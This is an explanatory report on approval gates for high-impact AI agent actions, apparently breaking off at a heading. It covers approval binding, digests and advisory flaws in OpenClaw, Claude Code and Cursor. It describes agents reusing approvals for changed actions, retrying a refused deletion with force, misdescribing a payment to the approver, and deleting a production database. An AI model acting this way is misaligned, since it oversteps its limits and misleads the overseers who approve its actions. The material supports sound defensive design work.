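# Human approval of high-impact AI agent actions: making an approval cover the exact target and parameters

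## High-impact agent actions and the approval step

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, together with the program that runs it. A user writes a request in ordinary language, and the agent can delete files, deploy a new version of a website, publish a page or email a customer, using the accounts and access rights its owner has given it. Mistakes in some of these actions can do serious harm, so many products make the agent pause until a person approves the action. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found run-time approval in 15 of the 21 production agents they examined.

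The approval step protects people only if the action that runs afterwards is the one they approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives a two-part test for this. Someone who has taken control of the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that executes. The second part has a precedent in European payment rules, under which the code a payer enters works only for the amount and payee they saw.

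### How an instruction becomes an effect

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of operations, each with a name and a schema (a description of the arguments the operation takes). To use one, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run that operation with stated arguments. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The surrounding program reads the arguments, runs the operation and returns the result. The model may then make another call, and this loop continues until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

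Because the request and its execution are separate steps, a developer can put an approval gate between them, which blocks the action until an authorised person approves it. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide documents a toolkit in which the developer marks a tool as needing approval, either for every call or only when code finds that the arguments meet a condition. When the model calls a marked tool, the program records the call as pending and pauses the run at the end of the turn. The application can then show a person the tool's name and arguments, collect their decision, and resume from the same point. It can also save the paused run to a database and resume it later, so the decision may come long after the request. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a similar feature in Amazon's agent service, which returns the function name and parameter values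 to the customer's application. The application then asks the user to approve or reject the call.

An approval gate has to sit where the operation runs. The model's provider runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. Anthropic notes that execution of these tools is normally complete by the time the application receives the call, so a gate in the application would come too late.

The surrounding program often does not make the change itself either. It sends a request to an executing service, the system that carries out the action and can still refuse it. That might be a cloud provider's storage interface, a deployment system, a publishing platform or a mail server; for a file on the agent's own machine, it is the operating system. The effect is the change this service makes, such as a deleted volume or a sent email. Until then, the action exists only as text that can be discarded.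 Executing services commonly check whether the credentials on a request permit the operation, but this does not establish that a person approved it, and many services have no record of the approval.

### What counts as high-impact

The approval step is for high-impact actions, those whose effects are costly, hard to reverse or visible to outsiders. Requiring approval for every call would be safe in theory, but AWS lists it as a mistake because reviewers who see every call start approving them without checking.

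Deleting a database that has no backup is a clear example of an irreversible action. A faulty deployment to a shop's checkout page can usually be reversed by restoring the previous version, but its impact is high because it affects every customer who tries to pay in the meantime. A company that publishes its quarterly results a day early can take the page down, but it cannot take back what readers have learned. Emailing one client's contract to another client is a small, inexpensive action, but the disclosure cannot be undone.

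These properties belong to a particular call, and the tool's name often does not reveal them. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios for when agents should ask first, gives the example of a user who wants generated files cleared out of a Downloads folder. An agent could reasonably move a thumbnail to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days. Permanently deleting the thumbnail removes that chance of recovery, even though the instruction is the same and the two calls can differ in a single argument. The target matters as much, since permanently deleting a disposable cache file does little harm but permanently deleting `thesis_final.docx` might be a disaster.

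Evidence from ten models is uneven on whether the model can be left to handle this itself. Making an action irreversible lowered the share of trials in which a model chose to go ahead by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Making the result visible to other people had almost no effect in most cases. The samples are small, with only three families of scenarios for each feature, and Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs for stakes and reversibility also changed something else. Still, the models responded least to visibility to outsiders, which is half of what makes publication and external email risky.

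AWS recommends classifying actions with fixed rules rather than a model, partly because a model reads untrusted material that could lead it to rate a dangerous request as harmless. In AWS's baseline, read-only operations run without approval, low-risk writes require one reviewer, and financial transactions, data deletion and external communications need stricter approval.

### One deletion, from instruction to effect

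Suppose a developer types "delete the old staging volume". A volume is a disk that a team rents from a cloud provider, and staging is the copy of a system where the team tests changes before customers see them. The request could refer to `staging-old`, which holds abandoned test data, or to `staging-2`, which was created earlier but which a colleague still uses. Each volume also has snapshots, which are backup copies.

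Two terms help in describing what can go wrong. The target of an action is the specific object, environment, account or recipient that it affects, here one of the volumes. The parameters are the other values that fix what it does, here whether the snapshots go too. In a bad run the action might change like this:

| Point on the path | The action at that point |
|---|---|
| What the developer means | Delete `staging-old`, keep its snapshots |
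| What the agent proposes | Delete `staging-2` and its snapshots |
| What the approver understands | Delete `staging-old`, keep its snapshots |
| What the cloud provider receives | Delete `staging-2` and its snapshots, detaching the volume by force |

The first mistake came from the word "old". The agent listed the volumes and chose the one with the earliest date, which was a reasonable interpretation but the wrong one. One purpose of an approval step is to catch this kind of mistake.

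The approval step fails to catch the mistake because of the approval card, the text or screen on which the approver decides. If the card reads "Delete the old staging volume?", it repeats the original instruction, and the developer agrees. The card doesn't show the volume's identifier or what will happen to the snapshots. Text written by the agent is generally a poor basis for the card. Kodathala and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to email a report to the user's boss. Its description of the email is accurate except that it leaves out a blind copy to somebody else, so a person who approves the card approves only what was described.

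The last difference arises after the approval. The cloud provider refuses the first request because a server is still using the volume. The agent tries again with an option that detaches the volume by force, and the surrounding program applies the earlier approval to the second attempt. The refusal strongly suggests that somebody needs the volume, but the approver, the only person who could have understood this, never sees it.

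A request can go wrong even if its text stays exactly the same, because the facts behind it can change. Even if the developer had correctly approved deleting `staging-old` on Monday, a colleague could have moved live data onto it by Tuesday. A premise of an approval is an outside fact that the approval depends on, such as "nobody needs what is on this disk".

### Four cases

How much the approval step protects depends on which of four arrangements is in place.

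Some systems have no approval step. The agent proposes a deletion, the program sends it, and only the limits on the agent's credentials can stop it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that one, ChatGPT's agent mode, worked this way. It operates a remote browser. They found no way to set permissions for that browser, and the agent freely did things there, such as opening Gmail, that required permission in ChatGPT's ordinary mode.

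In a second arrangement, the only gate is a sentence such as "always ask before deleting anything" in the agent's prompt or in an instruction file that the agent reads. No code enforces it. Wang and colleagues call this self-compliance by the model and consider it no better than a promise to behave. That may be slightly too harsh. When Pochampally gave three models explicit written rules about when to ask, they scored between 97.3% and 100%, and all of their few errors were unnecessary questions. Those test cases were short and tidy, though. Without such rules, the models asked much less often when they had to do the work themselves than when they only judged a proposed action; for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A written rule is therefore worth having, but if a model misreads it once, or follows a contrary instruction in a document it has opened, no later check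 stops the call.

In the third arrangement, the code makes the program wait for a person's approval, but the approval is unbound, meaning it isn't tied to the exact call. Kodathala and colleagues point to approvals that name only a run, a tool or a session, which an agent can reuse with other arguments once a person has granted them. The forced deletion of `staging-2` is another example. An approval can be unbound even when the program displays every argument accurately, because the program can build a new request after the person approves and execute that one.

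In the fourth arrangement the approval is bound: a technical link makes it valid for only one exact effect. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company software, has the program save the whole call when it reaches the gate, including the tool's name, the parameters and the specific objects that any names in the request refer to. After approval the program resumes the saved call, so the parameters cannot change before it runs. The reference design by Kodathala and colleagues instead stores the call on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach, and that machine executes only the stored call. Under either design, the forced retry on `staging-2` would count as a new action and need a new approval.

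The sections that follow are mainly about unbound and bound approvals, since from the approver's chair the two can look exactly alike.

### Approval, access and review afterwards

Approval determines whether an agent may take a specific action now, which is a separate question from what the agent has access to at all. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles the two separately. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a sandbox enforced by the operating system limits what the agent can reach, typically to the current workspace, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask.

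Access limits and approval can each make up for some of the other's failures. If the agent in the example holds credentials that work only for staging, a misunderstanding about "old" cannot lead it to delete production data, though it can still delete the wrong staging disk. When access is broad, more depends on each approval. Wang and colleagues trace the Replit agent's deletion of a production database in July 2025 to write access that was too broad for a development task. Users can also grant access when they believe they are only approving an action. Michael and Roesner cite a survey of web agents by Zhang and Wang, who found a disconnect between the authorisation a user selects in an interaction and the broader one that takes effect in the system.

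Reviewing results afterwards is different because the action has already taken effect. OpenAI does this with logs of its own coding agents. After a security alert, an AI triage agent inspects the original request, tool activity, approval decisions and results, then sends its analysis to the security team for review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that lets it edit files in the working directory without prompts. Anthropic suggests this mode for users who prefer to review changes later, for instance in a version-control comparison. This works well for edits to tracked source code, but the mode also lets ordinary file-removal commands run in that directory, and the comparison won't show the deletion of a file that version control never recorded. Similarly, reviewing an email already sent to a client can reveal a mistake but can't stop the client from receiving it.

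### How products ask today

When Anthropic announced an automatic approval mode in March 2026, Claude Code still required approval for every file write and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In recent versions, interactive terminal sessions start in the automatic mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Products now present approval requests in four main ways.

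- Per action: in Claude Code's Manual mode, the program stops before most file edits, shell commands and network requests, and the user answers for each one.
- Per session: in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found that permission to read or delete files in a folder stays with the session in which the user gave it, even when the user reopens that session later.
- Per plan: in Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the task and writes a plan, and the user's approval of the plan also sets whether later edits will need approval one by one.
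- By an automated reviewer: in Codex, users can send eligible requests to a second agent, which, OpenAI explains, sees a compact transcript and the exact request and decides whether that action should run.

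## What it means for an approval to cover an exact action

Online banking faced this problem before AI agents did. Malware on a customer's computer can show them one payment while sending the bank another, so a code that proves only that the customer is present may authorise the wrong payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) deals with this by tying the code to the payment, which it calls dynamic linking.

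Under Article 5, the bank or other payment provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and generate a code specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid, so a code approving €200 for a plumber can't be used to pay the plumber €201 or to pay someone else. The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering and accept each code only once.

When a payer approves a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total and to the named payees. Read literally, this requirement doesn't fix how much each payee gets. When nobody knows the final amount at the outset, the authentication has to be specific to the maximum the payer agreed to. An approval can therefore cover either an exact amount or an exact limit.

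The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has confirmed that a provider need not compute the code on the payer's device. The wider payment rules are about to change. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026, and that the European Parliament has still to vote. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the new regulation's measures would start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication.

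An approval for a payment needs only two fields, the amount and the payee, because they cover nearly everything the payer cares about. Other actions need more fields. Someone approving the deletion of a cloud volume also cares which account the volume is in, what happens to its snapshots and whether the provider may detach it by force.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

A developer who looks to the EU's AI Act for a similar rule about agents will not find one. Its rule on human oversight is Article 14, which applies only to high-risk AI systems. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

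- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware that they may come to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The article doesn't require a person to approve individual actions, and it doesn't tie an approval to a particular action. A monitoring screen and a stop button might well satisfy its wording for many systems. It comes closest to tying approval to an exact action in its extra rule for remote biometric identification, where the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This ties the check to one specific identification, but it doesn't specify what the deployer may then do about the person identified.

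Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet either. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the EU moved the start date for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, cites delays in technical standards and national arrangements. An agent that tidies a team's cloud storage would usually fall outside both groups, so its developer has to find a specification elsewhere.

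### Seven properties of an approval

Kodathala and colleagues use dynamic linking as their model for agents. They first define the agent's reach as everything an attacker controlling the agent could read or change, including its memory, tools, chat with the user, the computer it runs on and any credentials stored there. They then define seven properties an approval should have.

- Independence from the agent: nothing within the agent's reach can read, forge, answer or reuse the approval. A "yes" in the agent's own chat fails this test, and so does a one-time code if the agent can read the secret that generates it.
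- Effect binding: the action that runs has the same digest as the action in the approval, and the approver's signature covers that digest.
- Single use with expiry: each approval has a time limit and leads to at most one execution.
- Trusted display: trusted code builds the approval card from the action itself, apart from one region labelled as the agent's explanation, and two different actions never produce the same card.
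- A record others can verify: someone who holds only the approver's public key can check that the approver's device signed this digest.
- Limited scope: if an approval extends to later actions, they must match every argument the person approved, except for any that the approval explicitly leaves open within a limit.
- Limits on repeated requests: an agent can't obtain approval by asking until somebody gives in. By default, the system that Kodathala and colleagues built allows one open card per session and locks the requester out after three refusals.

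An approval can have binding without trusted display, and vice versa. In the earlier example, a signature over the digest of the `staging-2` request would have bound the approval to that exact request, but the vague card would still have misled the person who signed. Even with all seven properties, someone can still approve a harmful action that the card describes accurately.

The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* adds a condition that the seven properties don't mention: approval binds "one exact effect to one exact state, never a goal". Its sample record for publishing a make-up quiz lists the course, the quiz, the student and the opening times, along with the preconditions that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it is still unpublished. If one of these facts changes, the approval no longer holds.

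An approval covers an action if the action that runs matches, in every respect that affects the outcome, what the approver saw and accepted. The approval must also not have been used or expired, and the assumptions behind it must still be true. Most of the engineering work is deciding what counts as a match.

### From the tool call to the signature

Kodathala and colleagues' reference design shows how the seven properties can work together. Its separate machine is a gateway between the agent and the services the agent uses. The agent holds only a token that lets it submit requests.

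When a tool call arrives, trusted code in the gateway records the operation, target and parameters in a standard form called an effect descriptor. The descriptor also names the user, session and agent, and includes an expiry time. Each tool has a fixed list of permitted arguments, and the gateway refuses a call that contains any others. The agent may attach an explanation, but this stays outside the descriptor.

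Next, the gateway computes the digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the record changes:

`h = SHA-256(JCS(descriptor))`

JCS is a standard for writing a structured record in exactly one way, with its fields in a fixed order. SHA-256 is a function that turns a text of any length into a 256-bit digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. Equal descriptors therefore always have the same digest, and we can assume that different descriptors have different digests.

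The gateway then consults its rules, which tell it to allow the call, refuse it or ask a person. If it has to ask, it stores the descriptor and gives the agent nothing but an identifier for the request. The approver opens a page on their phone, which comes directly from the gateway, and reads a card built from the descriptor. If they agree, the phone signs with a passkey, a secret key held on the device. A fingerprint or PIN permits the phone to use the key, and the phone sends out only the signature. The signature covers a second digest:

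`c = SHA-256(JCS({tag, digest: h, approval_id, nonce, grant_digest}))`

The tag is a fixed label for this type of approval, the nonce is a random value that is never reused, and the last field is empty unless the person also approves similar future actions. Because `h` is one of the inputs to `c`, the signature isn't valid for any other descriptor.

After checking the signature, the gateway waits for the agent to return with the identifier. It then marks the approval as used and executes the descriptor it stored. The agent doesn't have to resend the arguments, but if it does and their digest differs, the gateway returns an error and nothing runs. For services that carry out actions themselves instead of relying on a gateway in the middle, the gateway can issue a short-lived token that contains `h`, and the service checks the token before it acts.

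Most of the time this adds is the person's reading time, because the computing takes very little. On a laptop, holding a call for approval took a median of 3.5 milliseconds and verifying the signature took 3.4, not counting network delay.

### One deletion, field by field

In another version of the `staging-old` deletion example, the agent proposes the right volume. The approver sees the card at 10:00 and accepts it. All the values below are invented, including the digest `h = 5e1a…c07d`.

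| Field | Approved value | What changes | Does the approval survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Delete volume | Detach volume | No |
| Account | `team-staging` | `team-production` | No |
| Volume | `vol-7c31`, named `staging-old` | `vol-9d02`, named `staging-2` | No |
| Snapshots | Keep | Delete | No |
| Detach by force | No | Yes | No |
| Session | `s-118` | `s-119` | No |
| Expiry | 10:15 | The call arrives at 10:20 | No |
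| Order of the arguments | Outside the descriptor | The agent lists the snapshots first | Yes |
| Agent's explanation | Outside the descriptor | "Free up space" replaces "remove test data" | Yes |

The gateway refuses the late call even though its digest is still correct, because it checks the time separately. It refuses the other calls because their digests don't match. Changing the account, for instance, changes the descriptor, so the digest is no longer `5e1a…c07d`, the value the approver's signature covers.

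The refusal in the first row is reasonable even though detaching a disk sounds milder than deleting it. A server that is still writing to the disk could fail as soon as the disk is detached, and a gateway cannot check whether the approver considered this. A rule that allowed "milder" actions would also require someone to rank every pair of actions in advance.

The table also shows why a target needs more than a name. A colleague can rename `staging-2` to `staging-old`, and some identifiers are unique only within one account. The descriptor should include the account and the provider's permanent identifier, along with the readable name for the approver. Long content can be recorded as a digest. The lecture's quiz record includes a digest of the questions, so the approval covers every word of the quiz while the record stays short.

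### Four hard cases

If the gateway's deletion request to the cloud provider times out, the volume may or may not have been deleted. Under the single-use rule, the approval is used up when the execution starts, so a second attempt needs a new one. This is right for an email, because the client might otherwise receive two, but it seems unnecessarily strict for a deletion by permanent identifier, since repeating it does nothing if the first attempt worked. Many services let the sender attach a unique key to a request and perform requests with the same key only once. With such a key, the gateway can repeat the request under the original approval, as part of the same execution, provided that nothing in the request has changed.

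A program could instead mark the approval as used only after the provider confirms success. This would avoid wasting approvals, but the action could run twice if the confirmation got lost. For high-impact actions, asking for approval again is usually less harmful than running the action twice.

The paths `/srv/app/../data` and `/srv/data` lead to the same folder, so an approval for one should cover the other. The gateway therefore converts every path to a full one before it computes the digest. It also writes email addresses in lower case and reduces web addresses to a standard form. It follows symbolic links, which are entries that redirect to another location, only when the action runs on the gateway's own machine, because it can't determine where a link on another machine leads.

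Conversion can also go too far. Most Linux systems treat `Data` and `data` as different folders, while a Mac in its usual configuration treats them as the same one. If a gateway ignored capitalization everywhere, the two Linux folders would share a descriptor, and an agent could delete one using an approval for the other. This is worse than failing to recognize two names for the same folder, which only leads to one extra approval request. Executing the stored descriptor reduces the danger, because the gateway then acts on the path shown on the card, even if the agent meant a different one.

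If the record includes the time of the request, and a program rebuilds the record after approval using the current time, the digest won't match. The program can avoid this by keeping the original record. A time can also be part of the action's effect, such as when the quiz opens for students or when a company releases its results to investors. An approval has to cover these times as strictly as it covers a recipient.

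An approver may also want to edit the request, for example to keep snapshots that the card says will be deleted. Kodathala and colleagues treat such edits as legitimate, since the person making them has the authority to do so. The edited request is still a new action with a new digest, so the gateway should rebuild the card and have the approver sign that version. A signature on the old digest would record approval of the version they rejected. If the deletion needs two approvers and the second edits the request, the first has to approve again.

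### Whether exact binding is too brittle

Approvals under this scheme could often fail to match the action, because agents rephrase their calls, tool updates add new default settings, and two programs can write the same number differently. Kodathala and colleagues found an example in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source library whose approvals also depend on a digest. It writes decimal numbers as Python does, so three of five sample numbers would have given a different digest in a checker written in another language. The mismatch blocks the action instead of letting a wrong one through, but it would still annoy the person who has to approve the same thing twice. People stop reading the approval cards after enough of these false alarms.

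An approval should be bound to the action's effect rather than its syntax. Trusted code should remove differences that can't affect the outcome, such as spacing, field order or alternative spellings of a path, and fill in the defaults explicitly. If an update changes a default from keeping snapshots to deleting them, the approval should fail even though the agent's text is the same. A check of the text alone would miss this change.

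An exact approval requires someone to know the action's consequences. For deleting a volume, a developer can list the relevant fields in an afternoon, but for a shell command the list has no clear end, because a short line of text can start a program that does almost anything. The gateway marks commands that contain inline code with a warning and always requests approval for tools that have no declared arguments. In such cases it can guarantee that the approved text runs, but not what the text will do. A company that wants exact approvals for deployments should therefore give its agent a specific deployment tool and no access to a general command line.

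Kodathala and colleagues offer some evidence that binding need not prevent agents from finishing harmless tasks. All 97 such tasks from AgentDojo, a public test set for agents, finished under every bound design, with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task. However, the experiment replayed the test set's prepared calls with simulated approvers. It didn't include a live agent that reworded its requests after an interruption, which is when brittleness would be most likely to appear.

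When some details of an action are still open, an approval could set an exact limit, just as the payment rules let a payer agree to a maximum amount. For example, an approver might allow a deployment to start "at most 20 servers". The approver then knows how much freedom they have given.

### What the proofs assume

Kodathala and colleagues checked their design with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways to defeat a protocol over any number of sessions. The agent in their model is entirely hostile: it chooses every call, sees every signature and can send the gateway any message it likes. The main result is that whenever an action runs under an approval, the person approved that same action beforehand. This holds under three assumptions:

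- The person decides from the trusted fields on the card, and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner of the device can register the first passkey for an account.
- The page that requests the signature shows the card that belongs to it. Passkeys sign a value without displaying it, so the phone itself can't check this.

When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found a failure. Without the first, for example, an agent can explain a payment of 500 to a stranger as "5 to Alice", and a person who trusts the explanation will accept it. The signature still covers the real payment, so the record would accurately show what the phone signed but misstate what the person believed. The single-use property needs none of the three assumptions.

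The proofs cover a model of the gateway, not the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement it. They also assume that different descriptors always produce different cards, which the researchers support with automated tests. Perhaps more importantly, the model starts with a finished descriptor. If the developer left out the force-detach option, every theorem would still hold for the incomplete descriptor, but the approver would never see that option.

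### Whether a second device helps

The reference gateway shows the card on the approver's phone. Kodathala and colleagues compared this setup with a version that showed the same card on the agent's own computer and collected no signature. The two versions gave the same result in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons and in every AgentDojo test. The three exceptions arose because only the phone version offered to allow similar actions in future, so the second device itself had no measurable effect in these tests.

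This result is weaker evidence against using a phone than it seems. The definition of the agent's reach includes the agent's computer, but no experiment tampered with what that computer displayed, so a trustworthy card on the computer was bound to do as well as one on a phone. The experiments also used simulated approvers, so they can't show whether people pay more attention to a request on a separate device.

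The result suggests that a team using unbound approvals will gain more from binding each one to the exact action, and from building the approval card from the real call, than from sending the same vague question to a phone. A second device becomes worthwhile if someone could take over the agent's computer, or if the team must later prove to an outsider what a person approved.

### Signed approval records

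Most approvals are recorded only in a database that the system's operator can edit. That may be enough within a small team, but it is less useful to an auditor, or to a customer who disputes that anybody authorised the deletion of their data.

Microsoft's approval design binds each approval to an exact action but doesn't use a signature. Kodathala and colleagues describe it as the strongest outside design they tested. They report that the digest covers the whole action, an approval works only once, and a language model's output can't replace a human decision. The design leaves it to the surrounding application to limit how many requests an agent can open. The toolkit's developers accepted the design, ADR 0030, on 11 June 2026. It is an architecture decision for one project, not an industry standard.

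A proposal for signed records comes from Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*. Its action record has separate fields for the target and the parameters, much like the effect descriptor. The approver signs a digest of this record together with further details that limit where and when the approval counts:

- the service that is supposed to act on it;
- the exact version of the policy that required the approval;
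- a random value and an expiry time;
- the number of approvers needed, where the policy asks for several;
- optionally, a digest of what the approver's screen displayed.

Another random value identifies the attempt and has to be the same for all approvers. This prevents someone from assembling two approvals from signatures given on separate occasions. The agent that proposes an action may never approve it. If the agent gives a reason for its request, the approver signs that reason too, so the record preserves what the agent claimed at the time.

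The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Version 11 dates from August 2026 and expires on 10 February 2027. It is intended to become a standard, but for now it should be cited only as work in progress, and developers should expect the format to change.

In the draft, Schrock calls a receipt "evidence, not authorization". It can show that a registered key signed a particular action, but not that the approver understood the action or that the action was legal or safe. Linking the key to a named person requires a separate directory. Someone who checks the receipt offline also can't tell whether a second service has accepted the same approval, so preventing reuse still requires a live check by the service that executes the action. Schrock therefore considers the arrangement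 strongest when that service verifies the approval itself before acting.

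## When the action that runs differs from the one approved

An agent can run something other than what a person approved, even if nothing changes in between. This happens when the approval names, displays or records less than the system executes. Suppose a developer approves the command `clean-cache` on a test server, but the system saves only the text of the command. If the agent then runs the same command on the production server, the system finds a matching approval and allows it, although the developer approved it only for the test server.

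A gate decides whether a person approved a pending action by comparing it with the part of the approved action that it stored, called the key. An approval therefore covers every action with the same key, which is safe only if those actions always have the same effect. In the example, the key is the command text, which is identical on both servers, so an approval for one server also covers the other. The approval card can fail in the same way, because a person who sees only part of an action can't distinguish two actions that differ in the rest. The digest of an effect descriptor is a good key if the descriptor is complete.

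### Seventeen published flaws

Security advisories show that real products have had this flaw. An advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw and usually names the version that fixes it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 advisories for three products. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. Two concern Claude Code, and two concern Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

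Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each advisory had to name three things:

- a version that fixes the flaw;
- an approval, an operator's policy or an allowlist entry (a saved rule that lets a command run without asking);
- a lasting effect outside what that approval, policy or entry covered.

The rules excluded errors in parsing commands, approvals that someone forged or that an agent granted to itself, and actions that ran without approval. Santos-Grueiro also left out four debatable advisories, including one that named no approver. The collection therefore shows what can go wrong when a product has an approval gate and someone has used it properly, but it provides no evidence about products without a gate. To check the selection, a language-model agent applied the rules to all 21 candidates and reached the same decision on 18.

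In five of the 17 cases, something changed after the approval, such as the content of an approved script, while nothing changed in the other 12. The vendors' labels support this division, since they put four of the five cases, and none of the 12, in the standard category for flaws where something changes after it is checked but before it is used.

### What the twelve approvals left out

| Left out | Cases | What the person approved | What ran | What would have prevented it |
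|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 4 | A command, as shown or with certain arguments | The command with hidden or different arguments | The full argument list |
| Program | 2 | A command as shown, or one inside a wrapper | A different program | The exact program, including any inner one |
| Working directory | 2 | A command in one folder, or trust in one folder | The command in another folder, or another folder's automatic commands | The folder's verified identity |
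| Machine | 2 | A command or file transfer on one machine | The same on another machine | The machine's identifier |
| Environment settings | 1 | A request | The request with changed settings | A digest of the settings |
| Software version | 1 | A plugin at a fixed version | The latest code on a branch with the same name | A check of the version fetched |

**Arguments.** In two of the four cases, the approval text could leave out arguments, so careful reading would not have helped the approver. Cursor's installation dialog showed a command without its arguments. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-32052* (2026) describes a similar fault in OpenClaw, whose approval text could omit arguments when one program started another. In the third case, OpenClaw checked an allowlisted command but executed a different list of arguments. In the fourth, someone approved one exact command with "Allow Always",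 and OpenClaw later accepted the same program with other arguments. The difference can be serious, because a disk tool might list volumes with one argument and delete them with another.

OpenClaw used the text on the approval card to identify an approval, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026). It had tidied this text for display but ran the original, so two different programs could share one approval. The fix compares the approval with the exact arguments that will run. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-29607* (2026) describes a second flaw, which involved wrappers, programs that start other programs. When a user chose to always allow a wrapped command, OpenClaw could save the permission for the wrapper instead of the command. A different command inside the same wrapper could then run without a new approval.

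**Working directory.** A command to delete the folder `build` deletes whichever `build` is in the folder where the command runs. OpenClaw's reusable approvals didn't record where the command ran. The Claude Code case involved hooks, which are commands that a project sets to run automatically. A user's trust in one folder could let another folder's hooks run, because Claude Code didn't validate a link between working copies of a repository.

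One OpenClaw installation can run commands on several machines, which it calls nodes. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026) reports that the approval request for a command was not tied to a node, so an approval for one machine could work on another. OpenClaw now stores the node's identifier with the approval and refuses to run the command on any other node. A second case involved the same mistake in a saved permission for file transfers.

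**Environment settings.** A program can read named values, called environment variables, from the system that starts it. These values may determine which account or configuration a command uses without changing how the command looks. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* (2026) describes a flaw through which someone could reuse an approved OpenClaw request with different values. The entry rates its severity 2.0 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for the flaw that could run a command on the wrong machine. It explains that most single-operator installations don't rely on the affected approval path.

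**Software version.** Even a complete approval record offers no protection unless code compares it with what is about to run. In this case, the approval fixed the plugin to one commit, a snapshot of the code with its own digest, but Claude Code could fetch the latest code from a branch with the same name. The fix checks that the fetched commit has the approved digest.

OpenClaw's developers closed these gaps one at a time. Five consecutive versions, 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.26, addressed the inner program, the machine, the displayed arguments, the exact program and the environment settings, in that order. The last of them tied the arguments, folder, session and settings together in one record. Version 2026.8.1 still had to add the arguments, folder and machine to permissions that users save for reuse. Kodathala and colleagues read the code of version 2026.10.3 and found that its "allow always"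 permissions depended on the arguments and the folder.

A developer can avoid much of this by listing everything the executing code reads, then requiring a reason for each item the approval leaves out. Sometimes there is a good reason, as when someone who always allows a test command may well want it to work in every folder. Santos-Grueiro treats the breadth of a permission as a choice for the policy. But the approval then has to state that breadth, so that the person knows what they are granting.

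The 17 advisories are not a complete list. The GitLab Advisory Database also lists an OpenClaw flaw, fixed in version 2026.5.18, in which the approver could see only the beginning of a very long command, but the hidden ending still ran.

### How frameworks connect a "yes" to a call

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that runs the loop between the model and its tools. After a pause, the framework must match each answer to its pending call. Santos-Grueiro describes three ways of doing this. Santos-Grueiro consulted LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK on 11 October 2026, and later releases may work differently.

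- LangChain 1.4.4 goes by position, so the first answer applies to the first pending call, the second answer to the second call, and so on.
- OpenHands SDK 1.47.0 runs every pending action once the person confirms.
- OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 ties each decision to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, and looks up that decision when the tool is about to run.

Suppose an agent requests two calls in the same turn to delete the volumes from the earlier example. The first would delete `staging-2`, which a colleague still uses, and the second would delete `staging-old`. The developer wants to refuse the first call and approve the second.

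If the framework matches answers to calls by position, the correct answers are "no, yes". But the application might sort its cards and put `staging-old` at the top, so the developer, reading down, answers "yes, no". If the application passes the answers on in that order, the framework deletes `staging-2` and keeps `staging-old`. The application can prevent this by preserving the original order, but if it doesn't, the framework can't detect the error because only position links an answer to a call.

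If the framework releases every pending action, one confirmation deletes both volumes. A developer who reads both cards can refuse the whole batch and ask the agent to propose `staging-old` alone, but one who reads only the card for `staging-old` and confirms will delete the colleague's volume too.

With an identifier and a fingerprint, the "yes" applies to the second call wherever the card appears on the screen, and it becomes invalid if the call's arguments change. The two failures above follow from the matching rules, but Santos-Grueiro doesn't report an actual incident of either.

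Matching by fingerprint is the best of the three, but the fingerprint covers only the arguments. If the deletion tool reads the cloud account from an environment variable, the same arguments could delete a volume of the same name in another account. The working directory and the machine can also be missing from the arguments, as several of the OpenClaw cases show. A developer can make such values explicit arguments or add them to the fingerprint.

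Users can't always find out which method a product uses. Santos-Grueiro notes that the Codex documentation does not state what a one-time approval is tied to.

### An audit of ten runtimes

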